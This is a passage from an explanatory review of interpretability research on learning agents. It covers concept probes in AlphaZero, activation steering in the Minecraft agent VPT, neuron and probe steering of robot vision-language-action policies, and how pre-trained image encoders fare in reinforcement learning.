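The definitions of many chess concepts don't depend on who is playing. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, treat a concept as any function that assigns a number to a position. For example, the "bishop pair" is 1 if the player to move has a bishop on each colour of square, and 0 otherwise. They took concepts such as king safety, mobility and threats from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and added 116 of their own.

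AlphaZero starts from random weights and trains only on games against itself. It uses its network to guide a search through possible moves, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's move probabilities and the game's result. McGrath and colleagues trained it for a million steps and probed each of the network's 20 blocks of layers at many points during training. They used up to 100,000 positions from human games to train each probe and another 30,000 to test it. They limited how many activations a probe could use, so that it would not learn complex relations itself, and compared it with probes trained on the raw input and probes trained to predict a random number.

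The raw-input control matters here because a probe can easily read some chess concepts from the input alone. A probe could recover each player's piece counts from the input and from every layer at every stage of training, so recovering them is no evidence of learning. The difference in material between the two players, however, became predictable only after training. More complex concepts followed a broadly similar schedule in both training runs that the researchers probed.

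| Training steps | Change |
|---|---|
| 16,000 | Material begins to predict the network's evaluation of a position |
| 25,000 to 60,000 | The network adopts standard openings |
| 32,000 | Many concepts start to become easier to read, and king safety, threats and mobility begin to predict the evaluation |
| 64,000 | Probes for Stockfish's overall score reach an r² above 0.75 after ten blocks |
| 128,000 | Accuracy for Stockfish's score levels off, and the value of each piece approaches the conventional figure |

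The entries about the evaluation come from a separate analysis, which fitted a formula to predict the network's evaluation from the values of several concepts. The formula connects the concepts to an output, but only by correlation.

Former world champion Vladimir Kramnik provided some independent support for the schedule. Before he knew the other results, he looked at games between copies saved at different stages. He judged that the copy from 16,000 steps had a crude understanding of material and that the copy from 32,000 steps had a solid one. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in king safety.

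Concepts also appeared at different depths in the network. Probes for whether the opponent threatens checkmate became more accurate from block to block, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead without the search. Accuracy for threats in general peaked in an early block of the trained network and then dropped sharply. A researcher who probed only the last layer of a fine-tuned agent might therefore conclude that training had erased a concept that was still present in earlier layers.

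### What the chess probes leave open

McGrath and colleagues warn that even testing on new positions can't rule out that a probe detects something merely correlated with the concept. Their own probe for Stockfish's score may be an example. In all 12 of its most extreme errors in White's favour, White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish can leave such captures to its search, but accounting for them is more useful to AlphaZero's network. The probe had evidently learned to detect something close, but not identical, to Stockfish's score.

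There is also no value of r² above which a concept is definitely present. The researchers find a sharp jump during training more persuasive than any particular level. A low score is equally hard to interpret, because a probe that can use only a few activations may miss a concept that the network spreads over many squares of the board.

The researchers did not test whether AlphaZero's moves depend on the concepts, and they explain why this is difficult. If the opponent could capture a queen that is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety would put the king in check. One therefore can't change whether the queen is under threat without also changing whether the king is in check. Editing the network's activations avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that never occurs in play.

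Other researchers have since intervened on the network of Leela Chess Zero, an engine similar to AlphaZero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) used activation patching to study how the network looks ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) found that the network's learned priors can override its look-ahead, so a network can compute something useful about future moves and still output a move based on its priors.

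### What would show that pre-training supplied a concept

Bush and colleagues' Sokoban agent learned without any human solutions, yet a 1 by 1 probe predicted box push directions from its activations with a macro F1 of 0.93. The same score from an agent pre-trained on human solutions and then fine-tuned with reward would therefore not show that the concept came from pre-training. To credit pre-training, researchers would have to show that the concept appears earlier, more strongly or in a different form than in agents trained from scratch, and that the agent's behaviour depends on it.

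Anything that speeds up learning tends to make every concept appear after fewer steps, so a concept that appears earlier in one agent may only show that the agent learns faster overall. Comparing agents with equal scores helps to rule this out.

A stronger concept would mean a higher probe score, or a larger effect when researchers edit it, in agents that play equally well. The difference should also exceed the normal variation between training runs, which can be large. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, two of McGrath and colleagues' four AlphaZero runs preferred the traditional human reply, a pawn move, with probabilities of 89 and 86 per cent. The other two preferred a knight move, with probabilities of 93 and 89 per cent. If someone had compared an agent pre-trained on human games with only one of the runs that preferred the knight move, the pawn move would have seemed like something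 the agent had learned from people.

Human data might also lead a network to represent the game differently. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) found that the games of AlphaZero, which learned through self-play, contain features that human games lack. Even networks that have the same concept may encode it in different patterns of activation, which offers a way to trace where the concept came from. One could train a probe on the pre-trained network before fine-tuning and apply it, unchanged, to the finished agent. If the probe still works, the encoding probably survived from pre-training. The same probe should usually fail on agents trained from scratch, even if they have the concept, because nothing ties their encoding to that of the pre-trained network.

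Adding the old probe's weights to the finished agent's activations would then test whether behaviour depends on the inherited encoding. If it does, the Sokoban agent should push the box along the long route. If the agent doesn't take that route, the result is ambiguous, because fine-tuning could have kept the concept but changed how the network encodes it.

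## Changing concepts inside pre-trained agents: a Minecraft player and robot policies

Bush and colleagues changed where their Sokoban agent went by editing its activations, but that agent had learned only from reward. Researchers have since made similar edits to pre-trained agents: a Minecraft player that first learned from video of people playing, and robot policies built from models of images and text. The edits often change behaviour in roughly the expected way. Concepts are easier to trace to pre-training in the robot policies, because these contain neurons that correspond to words even though their later training never required them to output words.

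### How VPT learned to play Minecraft

In Minecraft, players collect materials from a world made of blocks and craft them into tools. VPT, short for Video PreTraining, is an agent that Baker and colleagues introduced in 2022. It plays the game from the screen image with a virtual keyboard and mouse. Jucys, Adamopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability in Action*, describe two stages of training:

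- behaviour cloning on 70,000 hours of video of people playing, with pseudo-labels, which are a model's estimates of the players' actions;
- reinforcement learning for more than 230,000 hours of game time, with a diamond pickaxe as the goal.

To make a diamond pickaxe, the agent has to chop wood, craft simple tools, mine stone, smelt iron and find diamonds. After both stages, it makes an iron pickaxe in about 80 per cent of games, finds diamonds in 20 per cent and makes the diamond pickaxe in 2 per cent.

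VPT has 250 million parameters, about 150 times as many as the standard Atari network. Convolutional layers process each frame, and a transformer then combines information from different frames using attention heads. For the current frame, a head computes a query q. For each frame j in memory, it has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, which are also lists of numbers. The weight of frame j and the output of the head are

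aⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ)

output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

A frame whose key matches the query contributes more to the output. VPT has four layers with 16 heads each, and its memory covers 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play.

### Attention, memory and single outputs

Jucys and colleagues examined one checkpoint, the agent already trained with reinforcement learning to obtain a diamond pickaxe. They wanted to know how it completes a task that takes 3 to 10 minutes with only about six seconds of memory. At least one of the 64 attention heads always gave a high weight to the last three or four frames. Some heads also gave high weights to a few older frames, such as one just after the agent broke a block of dirt or one showing the message that appears after making a stone pickaxe. The researchers suggest that these older frames help the agent tell which part of the task it has reached, but they call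 this speculative.

Attention patterns can also be unrelated to anything in the game. One head mostly attended to every fourth frame, even when the researchers showed the agent the same frame 1,000 times.

Removing the agent's memory gave clearer results. When the researchers reset the transformer at every step, leaving it only the current frame, the agent could still run to a tree and slowly chop one log, but it could not craft anything. Finding and hitting a tree therefore seems to require little more than the current image, while crafting depends on earlier frames.

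They also tried ablation, which means removing part of a network's activity and measuring the effect. They set each of the 8,192 outputs of the attention heads to zero, one at a time, for every frame of a 15-second recording. This changed the probability of attacking only when the agent was uncertain, and no single output made a difference when the probability was close to 0 or 100 per cent. The outputs may still be important, because the network may spread the same information over many of them.

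### Adding and subtracting a tree

Saliency maps highlighted the tree while the agent was chopping it. When the tree was far away, they highlighted the leaves more than the trunk. As with the Atari agents, these maps cannot show what concept the network is using, so the researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs.

To get a direction for "tree", they recorded the activations of one early transformer layer for two images. In one, the agent stood in front of a tree, and in the other it stood in a field without trees. They then changed the activations h during play:

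h′ = h + c(h_tree − h_field)

With c = 3, the agent kept punching the air even when no trees were around. With c = −3, it did not punch a tree directly in front of it. The researchers tried strengths from 1 to 10 and found that 3 worked best, but even at this strength, adding the direction made the agent lose some of its abilities.

These results fit the idea that the direction represents a tree, but it could also represent "attack now". VPT attacks with near certainty when a tree is right in front of it, so the two images differ in what the agent should do as well as in what they show. Replacing the tree-chopping image with one of the agent mining stone could help separate these explanations. If subtracting the stone-minus-field direction also stopped the agent from punching trees, the original direction would probably have more to do with attacking than with trees. Jucys and colleagues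 also don't describe a test with random directions of the same size, although random edits had often changed the agent's route too in the Sokoban experiments.

### A villager in place of a tree trunk

The most informative experiment tested what VPT would treat as a tree. Image models often recognise objects by features that tend to accompany them, so the researchers looked for villagers, the game's computer-controlled characters, standing under leaves. VPT sometimes attacked these villagers, but they quickly ran away and it stopped pursuing them.

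The researchers then built a "villager-tree" by replacing the trunk of an oak with a villager in brown clothes, with leaves and logs above it. Four invisible blocks held the villager in place and kept the agent from getting any closer. In most games, the agent went to the villager-tree and punched the villager repeatedly. In about 30 per cent of games, it killed the villager, which takes around 20 punches.

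In another test, the agent could choose between two villagers under leaves, one on each side. Over roughly 100 games, it went to each about half the time, though in several games it ran past both towards trees further away.

Jucys and colleagues conclude that VPT mistakes the villager for a tree trunk. If so, the agent's concept of a tree is looser than a person's and sometimes includes a brown, upright object under leaves. But the leaves and logs above the villager were real, so the agent may have correctly detected a tree and then hit whatever stood where the lowest log should be. In one recorded game, it punched the villager for about three seconds and then looked up to chop the logs.

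The agent also doesn't respond to villagers and trunks in exactly the same way. When the researchers allowed it to attack only if the probability of attacking was above 99 per cent, it left the villager alone but still chopped a real tree, though it later got stuck trying to dig through grass. The network therefore seems to have some information that distinguishes the two, even though the agent often treats them alike. Changing one feature at a time would show which ones matter. For example, researchers could dress the villager in another colour, remove the leaves or put a stone pillar under them.

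### What video taught and what reward added

Either stage of training could have produced VPT's concept of a tree. Players need wood early in the game, so the pre-training videos must contain many examples of people approaching trees and hitting them. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the agent for progress on a task that also begins with collecting wood. Jucys and colleagues examined only the checkpoint from after both stages, so we can't tell from their results which stage produced the concept.

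They compare themselves to a biology lab with a single rat, and warn that another training run might produce an agent that reacts differently to the villager. They also briefly tested STEVE-1, an agent that extends VPT to follow written instructions. When told to chop trees in a village, it spent several minutes destroying a house. Related agents can therefore make similar mistakes, but this test doesn't compare the same agent before and after reinforcement learning.

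Repeating the villager experiment with a copy of VPT saved before reinforcement learning would be a more direct test. If that copy attacked the villager just as often, the mistake probably came from pre-training on video. Researchers could also compute the tree direction in the earlier copy and add it to the later one, to see whether the encoding stayed the same through reinforcement learning. An agent trained from scratch would be harder to compare, since random play is unlikely to get far towards a diamond pickaxe, but it might learn a shorter task such as chopping logs.

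### Robot policies built from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy made by training such a model to output actions. For example, it might receive a camera image and the instruction "put the cup on the plate", and output movements of a robot arm.

Most of these policies learn by imitation, without a reward, so most studies of their internals test whether concepts remain after behaviour cloning rather than after reinforcement learning.

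One way to look for such concepts is to examine value vectors. In a transformer, each attention layer is followed by a feed-forward layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

FFN(x) = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i on input x, and wᵢ is the neuron's value vector, a fixed list of weights. The more active the neuron is, the more of wᵢ the layer adds to its output.

To find out whether a value vector wᵢ corresponds to a word, researchers treat it as if it were the model's final output. The model turns its final output into text by scoring every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. The score for token t is eₜ · wᵢ, where eₜ is a list of weights for that token. If the highest-scoring tokens are "slow", "slowly" and "slowest", the neuron pushes the model towards words about slowness.

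### Words that survive robot training

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared the robot policy π0 with PaliGemma, the vision-language model it was built from. They randomly chose ten value vectors from each of the 18 layers in both models. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least 4 of its top 30 tokens followed a common pattern, and separated semantic patterns from superficial ones, such as words that start with the same three letters.

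Meaningful patterns were about equally common in the two models. One vector in PaliGemma had top tokens related to computer mice and keyboards, and the top tokens for one in π0 included "tough", "strength" and "strongest".

The sample of 180 vectors per model is too small to rule out a modest loss. If about half the vectors are meaningful, chance alone could produce a difference of up to 10 percentage points between the models. Similar overall rates also don't show that individual vectors kept their meanings.

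Even so, this is better evidence about where concepts come from than anything from the Atari agents. Robot training teaches the policy to output actions, so it is unlikely to make a neuron associated with words for strength. That association almost certainly came from earlier training on text. However, the instructions in the robot data may help keep some words among the vectors' top tokens. When Häon and colleagues examined a version of the policy fine-tuned on more robot demonstrations, common words from the instructions appeared among those tokens about 1.2 times as often. Almost all of the largest changes were in action tokens, the rarely used tokens that the model reuses to represent movements.

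Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, made a similar comparison for DualVLN, a model that guides a robot through buildings. They checked every value vector and counted how many in each layer had "forward", "left", "right" or "stop" among their top 20 tokens. Direction words still appeared after navigation training, although DualVLN mostly outputs arrow symbols. Arrows had become more common among these tokens, particularly in the last layers.

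These neurons could be leftovers that no longer affect what the robot does. Training may also damage concepts in ways that counting words would not reveal. *Action QFormer* (2026) warns that training on actions can destabilise the inherited representations used to process language and link words to objects.

### Steering robots with words

To test whether the surviving concepts affect behaviour, Häon and colleagues chose groups of neurons whose value vectors matched a word such as "fast" and held their activations at a fixed value while the policy ran. They first did this in simulation with another policy, OpenVLA, on ten object-moving tasks. On average across settings, activating "fast" neurons made the arm move 27.73 per cent further per step than activating "slow" neurons. The effect varied widely, and in at least one setting it was close to zero.

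They then tested π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs action tokens, on a real robot arm. They first fine-tuned it on their own demonstrations, which varied in height (low, medium or high) in one task and in speed (slow, medium or fast) in the other. The instructions did not mention height or speed, so the fine-tuning data had no labels linking "low" to a low path.

Activating six "low" neurons produced the lowest paths over ten attempts, and activating "slow" neurons produced the smallest predicted movements. Activating random groups of neurons made little difference, and adding words to the instruction had less effect than activating the selected neurons. But activating the "high" and "fast" neurons gave results similar to the unmodified policy's. The researchers suggest that the policy's normal movements may already count as high and fast.

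In the speed test, the researchers ran all versions of the policy at once but had the robot carry out only the unmodified version's actions, to keep the conditions comparable. The result shows that steering changed what the policy would have done at each step, but not that the arm would have completed the task more slowly.

The "low" result is good evidence that neurons associated with a word can affect a matching physical movement, but weaker evidence that text pre-training supplied the whole concept. PaliGemma may have learned what "low" means in text and images, and the link between that word and an arm's movement could have come from robot demonstrations paired with instructions.

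Makowski and colleagues found smaller effects in DualVLN. Activating neurons for "left" and suppressing those for "right" increased left turns by 7.8 per cent and reduced right turns by 3.0 per cent. Activating "forward" and suppressing "turn" increased forward movement by 3.2 per cent and reduced left turns by 19.3 per cent, but right turns by only 0.8 per cent. Each test covered just five episodes, so the differences in strength may not be meaningful.

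### Steering with trained probes

A trained probe can give a more precise direction than a word. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained linear probes on four robot policies to predict the robot's position and its next action. The probes reached an r² between 0.81 and 1.00 for the gripper's position and between 0.53 and 0.99 for its orientation, but were less accurate for actions.

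Some of the policies receive measurements of the robot's position as input, which makes their high scores for position less informative than those of OpenVLA, which receives only an image and an instruction. The researchers report no probes on an untrained network or on the vision-language models before robot training, so the results do not show which stage of training made the information available.

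They then used the probes to steer. If a probe with weights w predicts a value ĉ above the desired maximum c_max, the smallest change to the activations that brings the prediction down to the maximum is

u = (c_max − ĉ)w / ‖w‖²

For example, if the probe's weights are (3, 4), its prediction is 10, and the maximum is 5, then u is (−0.6, −0.8). The controller adds nothing when the prediction is already within the desired range.

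The researchers used the policy π0.5 to compare this method with changing the instruction and with Häon and colleagues' value vectors. They measured how often the robot did what they wanted.

| Desired behaviour | Unmodified | Changed instruction | Value vectors | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold a bottle by its base (simulation) | 28% | 40% | 3% | 73% |
| Hold a mug by its handle | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
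| Pick a banana, not a metal fork, for a blender | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Pick a glass bowl, not a plastic one, for an oven | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

Value vectors worked well for the bowls but made the robot much less likely to hold the bottle by its base. They also kept the arm below a maximum height in about 74 per cent of attempts, but never made it reach a minimum height. A neuron's top words therefore don't reliably indicate how it affects a robot.

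Steering with probes was more effective, but it provides less evidence about pre-training. When a value vector matches "low", robot training probably did not create that link to language. Buurmeijer and colleagues trained their probes on the finished policy, so the directions they found could have come from any stage of training. The results also do not show that the policy knows metal is dangerous in a blender. For the real-robot tests, they trained each probe on 50 attempts by the unmodified policy, and the probe could have learned to distinguish the fork from the banana by colour or shape.

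### How instructions affect the robot's actions

If a policy understands its instructions, replacing "cup" with "mug" should matter much less than replacing it with "violin" when there is no violin in the room. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, tested two policies, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, with changes of this kind. They used 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the instructions in five ways:

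- they replaced a word with a synonym;
- they replaced it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple";
- they reversed a direction, such as "left" to "right";
- they replaced an object with one that was not in the scene;
- they removed the instruction completely.

The effect was measured with patching and with a faster method that estimates the result of patching from gradients. In GR00T, naming an absent object had almost the same estimated effect as using a synonym or a more general word. Reversing a direction had a much larger effect in the early layers, and removing the instruction had the largest effect in the late layers.

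The result for absent objects is evidence against a deep understanding of the instruction, at least in GR00T. The evidence for π0.5 is less certain. Its estimated effects were also small for absent objects and large for directions, but they had almost no correlation with the effects measured by actual patching (0.089, compared with 0.946 for GR00T). For directions, the estimated and measured effects had opposite signs.

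Large changes in output when a direction word is swapped don't prove that the policy understands the word either. Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so if the instruction changed from "left" to "right", they could tell that the policy's output had changed, but not whether the robot would now go right.

The test scenes may also make language seem less important than it is. Both policies had been fine-tuned on only ten tasks, with short instructions and similar layouts. A policy could often identify the task from the image alone. Wulff and Cangelosi report that *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) reached the stronger conclusion that fine-tuned robot policies are "effectively vision-only". In that study, when the policy had no instruction, supplying activations from the visual input was enough to restore nearly identical behaviour.

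Navigation models also differ in how much they depend on their instructions. Makowski and colleagues deleted groups of words from the instructions and measured whether the planned movement changed. It stayed the same in 48 per cent of samples for AwareVLN, but in only 3 per cent for NaVILA. AwareVLN may have filled in the missing words from context, so an unchanged movement does not always mean that a model ignores language.

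A robot policy can therefore retain concepts from pre-training even if they have little influence on a particular task. For example, a neuron for "mug" is of little use if every training scene with a mug requires the same movement.

### Robot policies before and after reinforcement learning

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, compared robot policies before and after training with reward. Their policies generate a short sequence of movements by starting with random noise and refining it over several steps. Small parts of the network, which the researchers call timestep modules, encode which step the policy has reached. They adjust a layer's normalised activations h with

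z = (1 + s) × h + b

The scale s and the shift b depend only on the step number, not on the camera image, the instruction or how much of the task the robot has completed.

To find which weights accounted for the benefit of reinforcement learning, the researchers restored some of each finished policy's weights to their values from before that training. The table shows the percentage of tasks each policy completed.

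| Policy and set of tasks | Before | After | Only timestep modules keep their new weights | Only attention and feed-forward layers keep their new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7 | 96.5 | 95.1 | 90.5 |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2 | 89.1 | 87.5 | 49.4 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8 | 69.2 | 69.6 | 54.6 |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 62.7 |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4 | 90.3 | 61.3 | 57.9 |
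| GR00T N1.6, LIBERO-Spatial | 75.6 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 84.6 |

In π0.5, the new timestep modules accounted for most of the improvement on all four sets of tasks. On ManiSkill, for example, they preserved 97 per cent of the improvement, while the new attention and feed-forward layers preserved 15 per cent. In GR00T N1.5, neither group of weights preserved much of the improvement without the other. In GR00T N1.6, either group was enough on its own.

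The results for π0.5 suggest that reward mostly improved how the policy used abilities it already had. An adjustment that is the same for every image cannot identify a mug by itself, so the policy probably already had most of the information about objects it needed. That information could have come from text and images or from robot demonstrations, and the experiment does not separate these sources. The adjustment could still change how later layers respond to a mug, but Oh and colleagues measured task success rather than particular concepts, so their results do not show whether those responses changed.

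*RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) makes a more direct comparison by probing vision-language models as they learn from reward in four environments. Probe accuracy stayed fairly stable in the image encoder but rose in the middle and final layers of the language model. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have made visual information easier to read in the later layers without adding much to the encoder. A researcher who probed only the later layers might conclude that reward had taught the model a concept that its image encoder already contained.

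## Pre-trained image encoders in control agents

A vision-language-action model takes both its vision and its language from pre-training. In a simpler kind of agent, pre-training supplies only an image encoder g, which turns each camera image o into a list of features z. A policy π that starts from random weights then chooses the action a:

z = g(o), a ~ π(a | z)

Researchers usually train the encoder on photographs or video, without rewards, and then decide how much of it to update during training on the control task. If they freeze the encoder, they train only the policy. Full fine-tuning updates all of the encoder's weights along with the policy, and partial fine-tuning updates only some layers, usually the last ones. If the pre-trained features already contain what the policy needs, in a form it can use, freezing them should barely reduce performance.

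### A game that needs only one number

MSR Jump is so simple that one can write down the perfect policy. A block moves right across the screen and has to jump over an obstacle. If d is the horizontal distance between them in pixels, the policy is

π*(d) = jump if d = 14, otherwise move right

Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, made 140 versions of this game by moving the obstacle. They trained an agent with reward on half of them, copied its encoder into a new agent, and trained that agent with reward on the other half, with the encoder either frozen or fine-tuned. The agent with the frozen encoder did much worse than one trained from scratch, even though pre-training on almost the same game, rather than on photographs, should have made transfer easy. The agent with the fine-tuned encoder did well.

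To test whether the frozen features contained the distance, the researchers trained linear probes on images from the second half of the games. One probe predicted d and another predicted the best action. The researchers also counted how many of each state's five nearest neighbours in feature space required the same action.

| Measure | Frozen | Fine-tuned | Randomly initialised |
|---|---|---|---|
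| Mean squared error for the distance | 0.94 | 0.79 | – |
| Best action predicted correctly | 100% | 100% | – |
| Neighbours that require the same action | 91.41% | 98.75% | 82.98% |

The frozen encoder's output contained all the information needed for perfect play, but the agent still failed. One reason may be that the probe had an easier task than the agent. The probe was trained with the correct answer for every image, while the agent had to learn from rewards which actions were good.

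The scale of a feature could also matter. Suppose the encoder represents the distance as a number that changes by only 0.01 per pixel, while its other features change by whole units when the obstacle's height changes. A probe can compensate by giving the distance a weight of 100. A policy that starts with small weights and changes them in small steps would take far longer to do the same. Fine-tuning the encoder can reduce this time by making the feature larger.

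Arnold and Sha similarly propose that fine-tuning emphasises information that makes decisions easier, and the neighbour counts support this. Images of the block 15 and 14 pixels from the obstacle look nearly the same but require different actions. With the frozen encoder, about one neighbour in 12 required a different action, compared with one in 80 after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned features were also more robust to image rotations of a few degrees.

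However, the grouping that the neighbour counts measure could be a result of successful learning rather than its cause, because a network that has learned to play well will tend to group states by action. The random encoder's high figure may also be partly due to how often "move right" is the correct action.

A probe could decode the distance to the obstacle, a high-level concept, from the pre-trained encoder, but this information was not useful to the new agent. The results also do not show that pre-training made distance decodable, because the researchers did not probe a randomly initialised encoder for it.

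### Which layers needed to change

Arnold and Sha then compared the encoders layer by layer, using probes that predicted the return from each action. In MSR Jump, the frozen and fine-tuned encoders had similar errors in all three convolutional layers and differed only in the fully connected layer after them. Freezing the convolutional layers and fine-tuning the rest did no harm, but also freezing the fully connected layer slowed learning. In a task with a simulated walking robot, the errors diverged after the second of four convolutional layers. The early layers apparently computed features useful for both the old and new tasks.

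The researchers also tested an encoder trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They used it in Habitat, a simulator of realistic indoor scenes in which the agent learns from reward to reach a given point. Freezing the whole encoder worked better than training from scratch. Fine-tuning all of it brought no clear improvement, but the best learning rate was the smallest they tried, so the fine-tuned encoder barely changed. Agents learned faster and did better when the researchers froze the early layers and fine-tuned the later ones.

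The Habitat result suggests that pre-training on photographs can supply features that are hard to learn from reward in a visually complex scene. It doesn't show which features helped, since early layers can help by detecting edges and textures as well as parts of objects.

### Agents that meet a new table or a foggy night

A pre-trained encoder may have an advantage only when the scene changes. Jones, Zhou and Pattinson (2025) tested this in *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using the reinforcement learning algorithm DreamerV3. DreamerV3 is model-based, meaning it learns to predict the results of its actions. It then trains its policy on predicted sequences of states and rewards.

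The researchers replaced DreamerV3's encoder, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with one of two pre-trained vision transformers, DINOv2 or CLIP. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and use attention to combine information between them. DINOv2 was trained on 142 million unlabeled images, and CLIP on 400 million images paired with text. The researchers either froze each encoder, fine-tuned all of it, or fine-tuned only the last quarter of its layers.

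In one task, a robot arm picked up an object and moved it to a marked position. In the other, a car drove along a busy motorway. After training, the researchers replaced the light wooden table with a darker one, and made the weather and light on the motorway worse. They measured performance as

G_norm = (G_agent − G_random) / (G_max − G_random)

so that an agent acting at random scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. The percentages in the table are losses relative to performance in familiar scenes.

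| Encoder | Darker table | Motorway, weaker change | Motorway, stronger change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 106% loss | 79% loss | 87% loss |
| Fully fine-tuned | Worse than random | Kept much of its performance | Collapsed |
| Partially fine-tuned | Stayed high (DINOv2: 28% loss) | Stayed high | Stayed high |
| Frozen | Stayed high | DINOv2: 6% loss | DINOv2: 33% loss |

A loss of more than 100 per cent means the agent did worse than one acting at random. When the table was darker, the agents trained from scratch and the fully fine-tuned ones tended to turn the camera away from it.

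For the robot arm, the order was nearly reversed in familiar scenes. The encoder trained from scratch did best, and the pre-trained encoders did better the more the researchers fine-tuned them. Partial fine-tuning was a good compromise. Under the most severe changes, it did better than both freezing the encoder and fine-tuning all of it in three of four comparisons.

Yuan, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Pre-Trained Image Encoder for Generalizable Visual Reinforcement Learning*, found that full fine-tuning similarly reduced the performance of agents that learned from reward without a model of the environment. Their encoder was a ResNet, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. When unfamiliar videos played behind a simulated walking robot, agents scored 600 with a frozen encoder and 455 with a fine-tuned one. Even in the frozen encoder, the running averages used to normalise activations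 kept adapting to the new images.

### What the encoders forgot

Jones and colleagues looked for two changes inside the encoders that could explain these results. The first was a loss of visual invariance, meaning that the same kind of scene no longer produces similar features when its appearance changes. They projected DreamerV3's representations of the light and dark tables onto a plane using UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The two tables formed separate clusters with the encoder trained from scratch, but overlapping ones with the frozen encoders. The clusters gradually separated as the amount of fine-tuning increased.

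Overlap in such a projection is weak evidence on its own, because UMAP distorts distances and a useless encoder that gave the same output for every image would also produce overlap. The evidence is stronger alongside the performance figures, which show that the agents with overlapping representations could still do the task. Even then, it shows that the encoder ignored the table's colour but not that it recognised the object on it.

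The second change was forgetting, which the researchers measured by taking the encoders out of the trained agents and testing whether they could still distinguish the categories in ImageNet. They set aside a fifth of a sample of 20,000 photographs as test images, and predicted each test image's category from those of the five photographs with the most similar features among the rest. Accuracy was clearly lower for partially fine-tuned encoders than for frozen ones, and very poor for fully fine-tuned ones.

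This comes closer than anything in the Atari studies to measuring what happens to pre-trained knowledge during reinforcement learning. But a nearest-neighbour test depends on which differences between images affect the features most. If fine-tuning made the features much more sensitive to the robot's distance from an object, two photographs of dogs might no longer be neighbours, even if the features still contained enough information to identify a dog. Training a new linear probe on each encoder would help distinguish information that was lost from information that became less prominent.

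ImageNet accuracy correlated strongly with performance under the most severe changes, at 0.92 for driving and 0.86 for the robot arm. A measure of how well the encoder's attention picked out whole objects also had correlations of about 0.8. However, each correlation rests on only about six points, from two encoders at three levels of fine-tuning. Partially fine-tuned encoders also usually did better than frozen ones even though they retained less from ImageNet, so retention can't be all that matters.

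In attention maps for the dark table, the frozen and partially fine-tuned versions of CLIP gave high attention to the object that the robot had to pick up, while the fully fine-tuned version spread its attention more widely and gave more of it to the table. Jones and colleagues suspect that the fully fine-tuned version had learned to use details of the original table's wood. Placing a strip of the original texture on the dark table would test this, because an agent that relied on the wood should recover some of its performance.

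### A dispute about model-based agents

The benefits Jones and colleagues found were surprising because an earlier, larger comparison had found almost none. In *The Surprising Ineffectiveness of Pre-Trained Visual Representations for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2024) put frozen encoders into DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two model-based algorithms that learned from reward. DreamerV3 trained on ten tasks, including balancing a pole and stacking cubes. TD-MPC2 trained on only five of these, with fewer encoders, because it needed so much computation. Agents trained from scratch usually learned at least as fast as those with pre-trained encoders, and did better on average when tested with colours, sizes and objects held back from training.

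Schneider and colleagues pre-trained some encoders on images from the control tasks, and these also did worse than training from scratch. The images used in pre-training therefore don't fully explain the poor performance.

They then examined the agents' predictions in a separate task, swinging up a pendulum. Errors in predicting the next state had little relation to performance (a correlation of −0.22), but errors in predicting rewards had a stronger one (−0.66). Projections of the agents' states separated high rewards from low ones more clearly when the agents were trained from scratch. The researchers suggest that pre-training may have discarded visual details that matter for reward, since it involved no rewards. The correlation doesn't establish this, and one encoder had low reward errors but still performed poorly.

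Jones and colleagues partly agree with this result, as they found no statistically significant difference in learning speed between any of their encoders. Full fine-tuning did not speed up learning either, which counts against the idea that pre-trained encoders slow learning because their features can't adapt. They propose instead that DreamerV3's convolutional encoder learns useful features quickly by itself.

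The disagreement concerns unfamiliar scenes. Srivastava, Sathish and Rao (2026) tested these in a more controlled way in *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content*. Their agents learned from reward to find an object, such as a bed or a fridge, in one of five simulated houses. The researchers then changed the house's appearance but kept its floor plan, object positions and the agents' starting points. They used the same frozen DINOv2 encoder with TD-MPC2 and with PPO, which does not learn a model of the environment. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent found the object.

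| Agent | Training house | All changes together |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained from scratch | 0.94 | 0.29 |
| PPO, frozen MAE | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| PPO, frozen I-JEPA | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| PPO, frozen DINOv2 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| TD-MPC2, trained from scratch | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| TD-MPC2, frozen DINOv2 | 0.99 | 0.83 |

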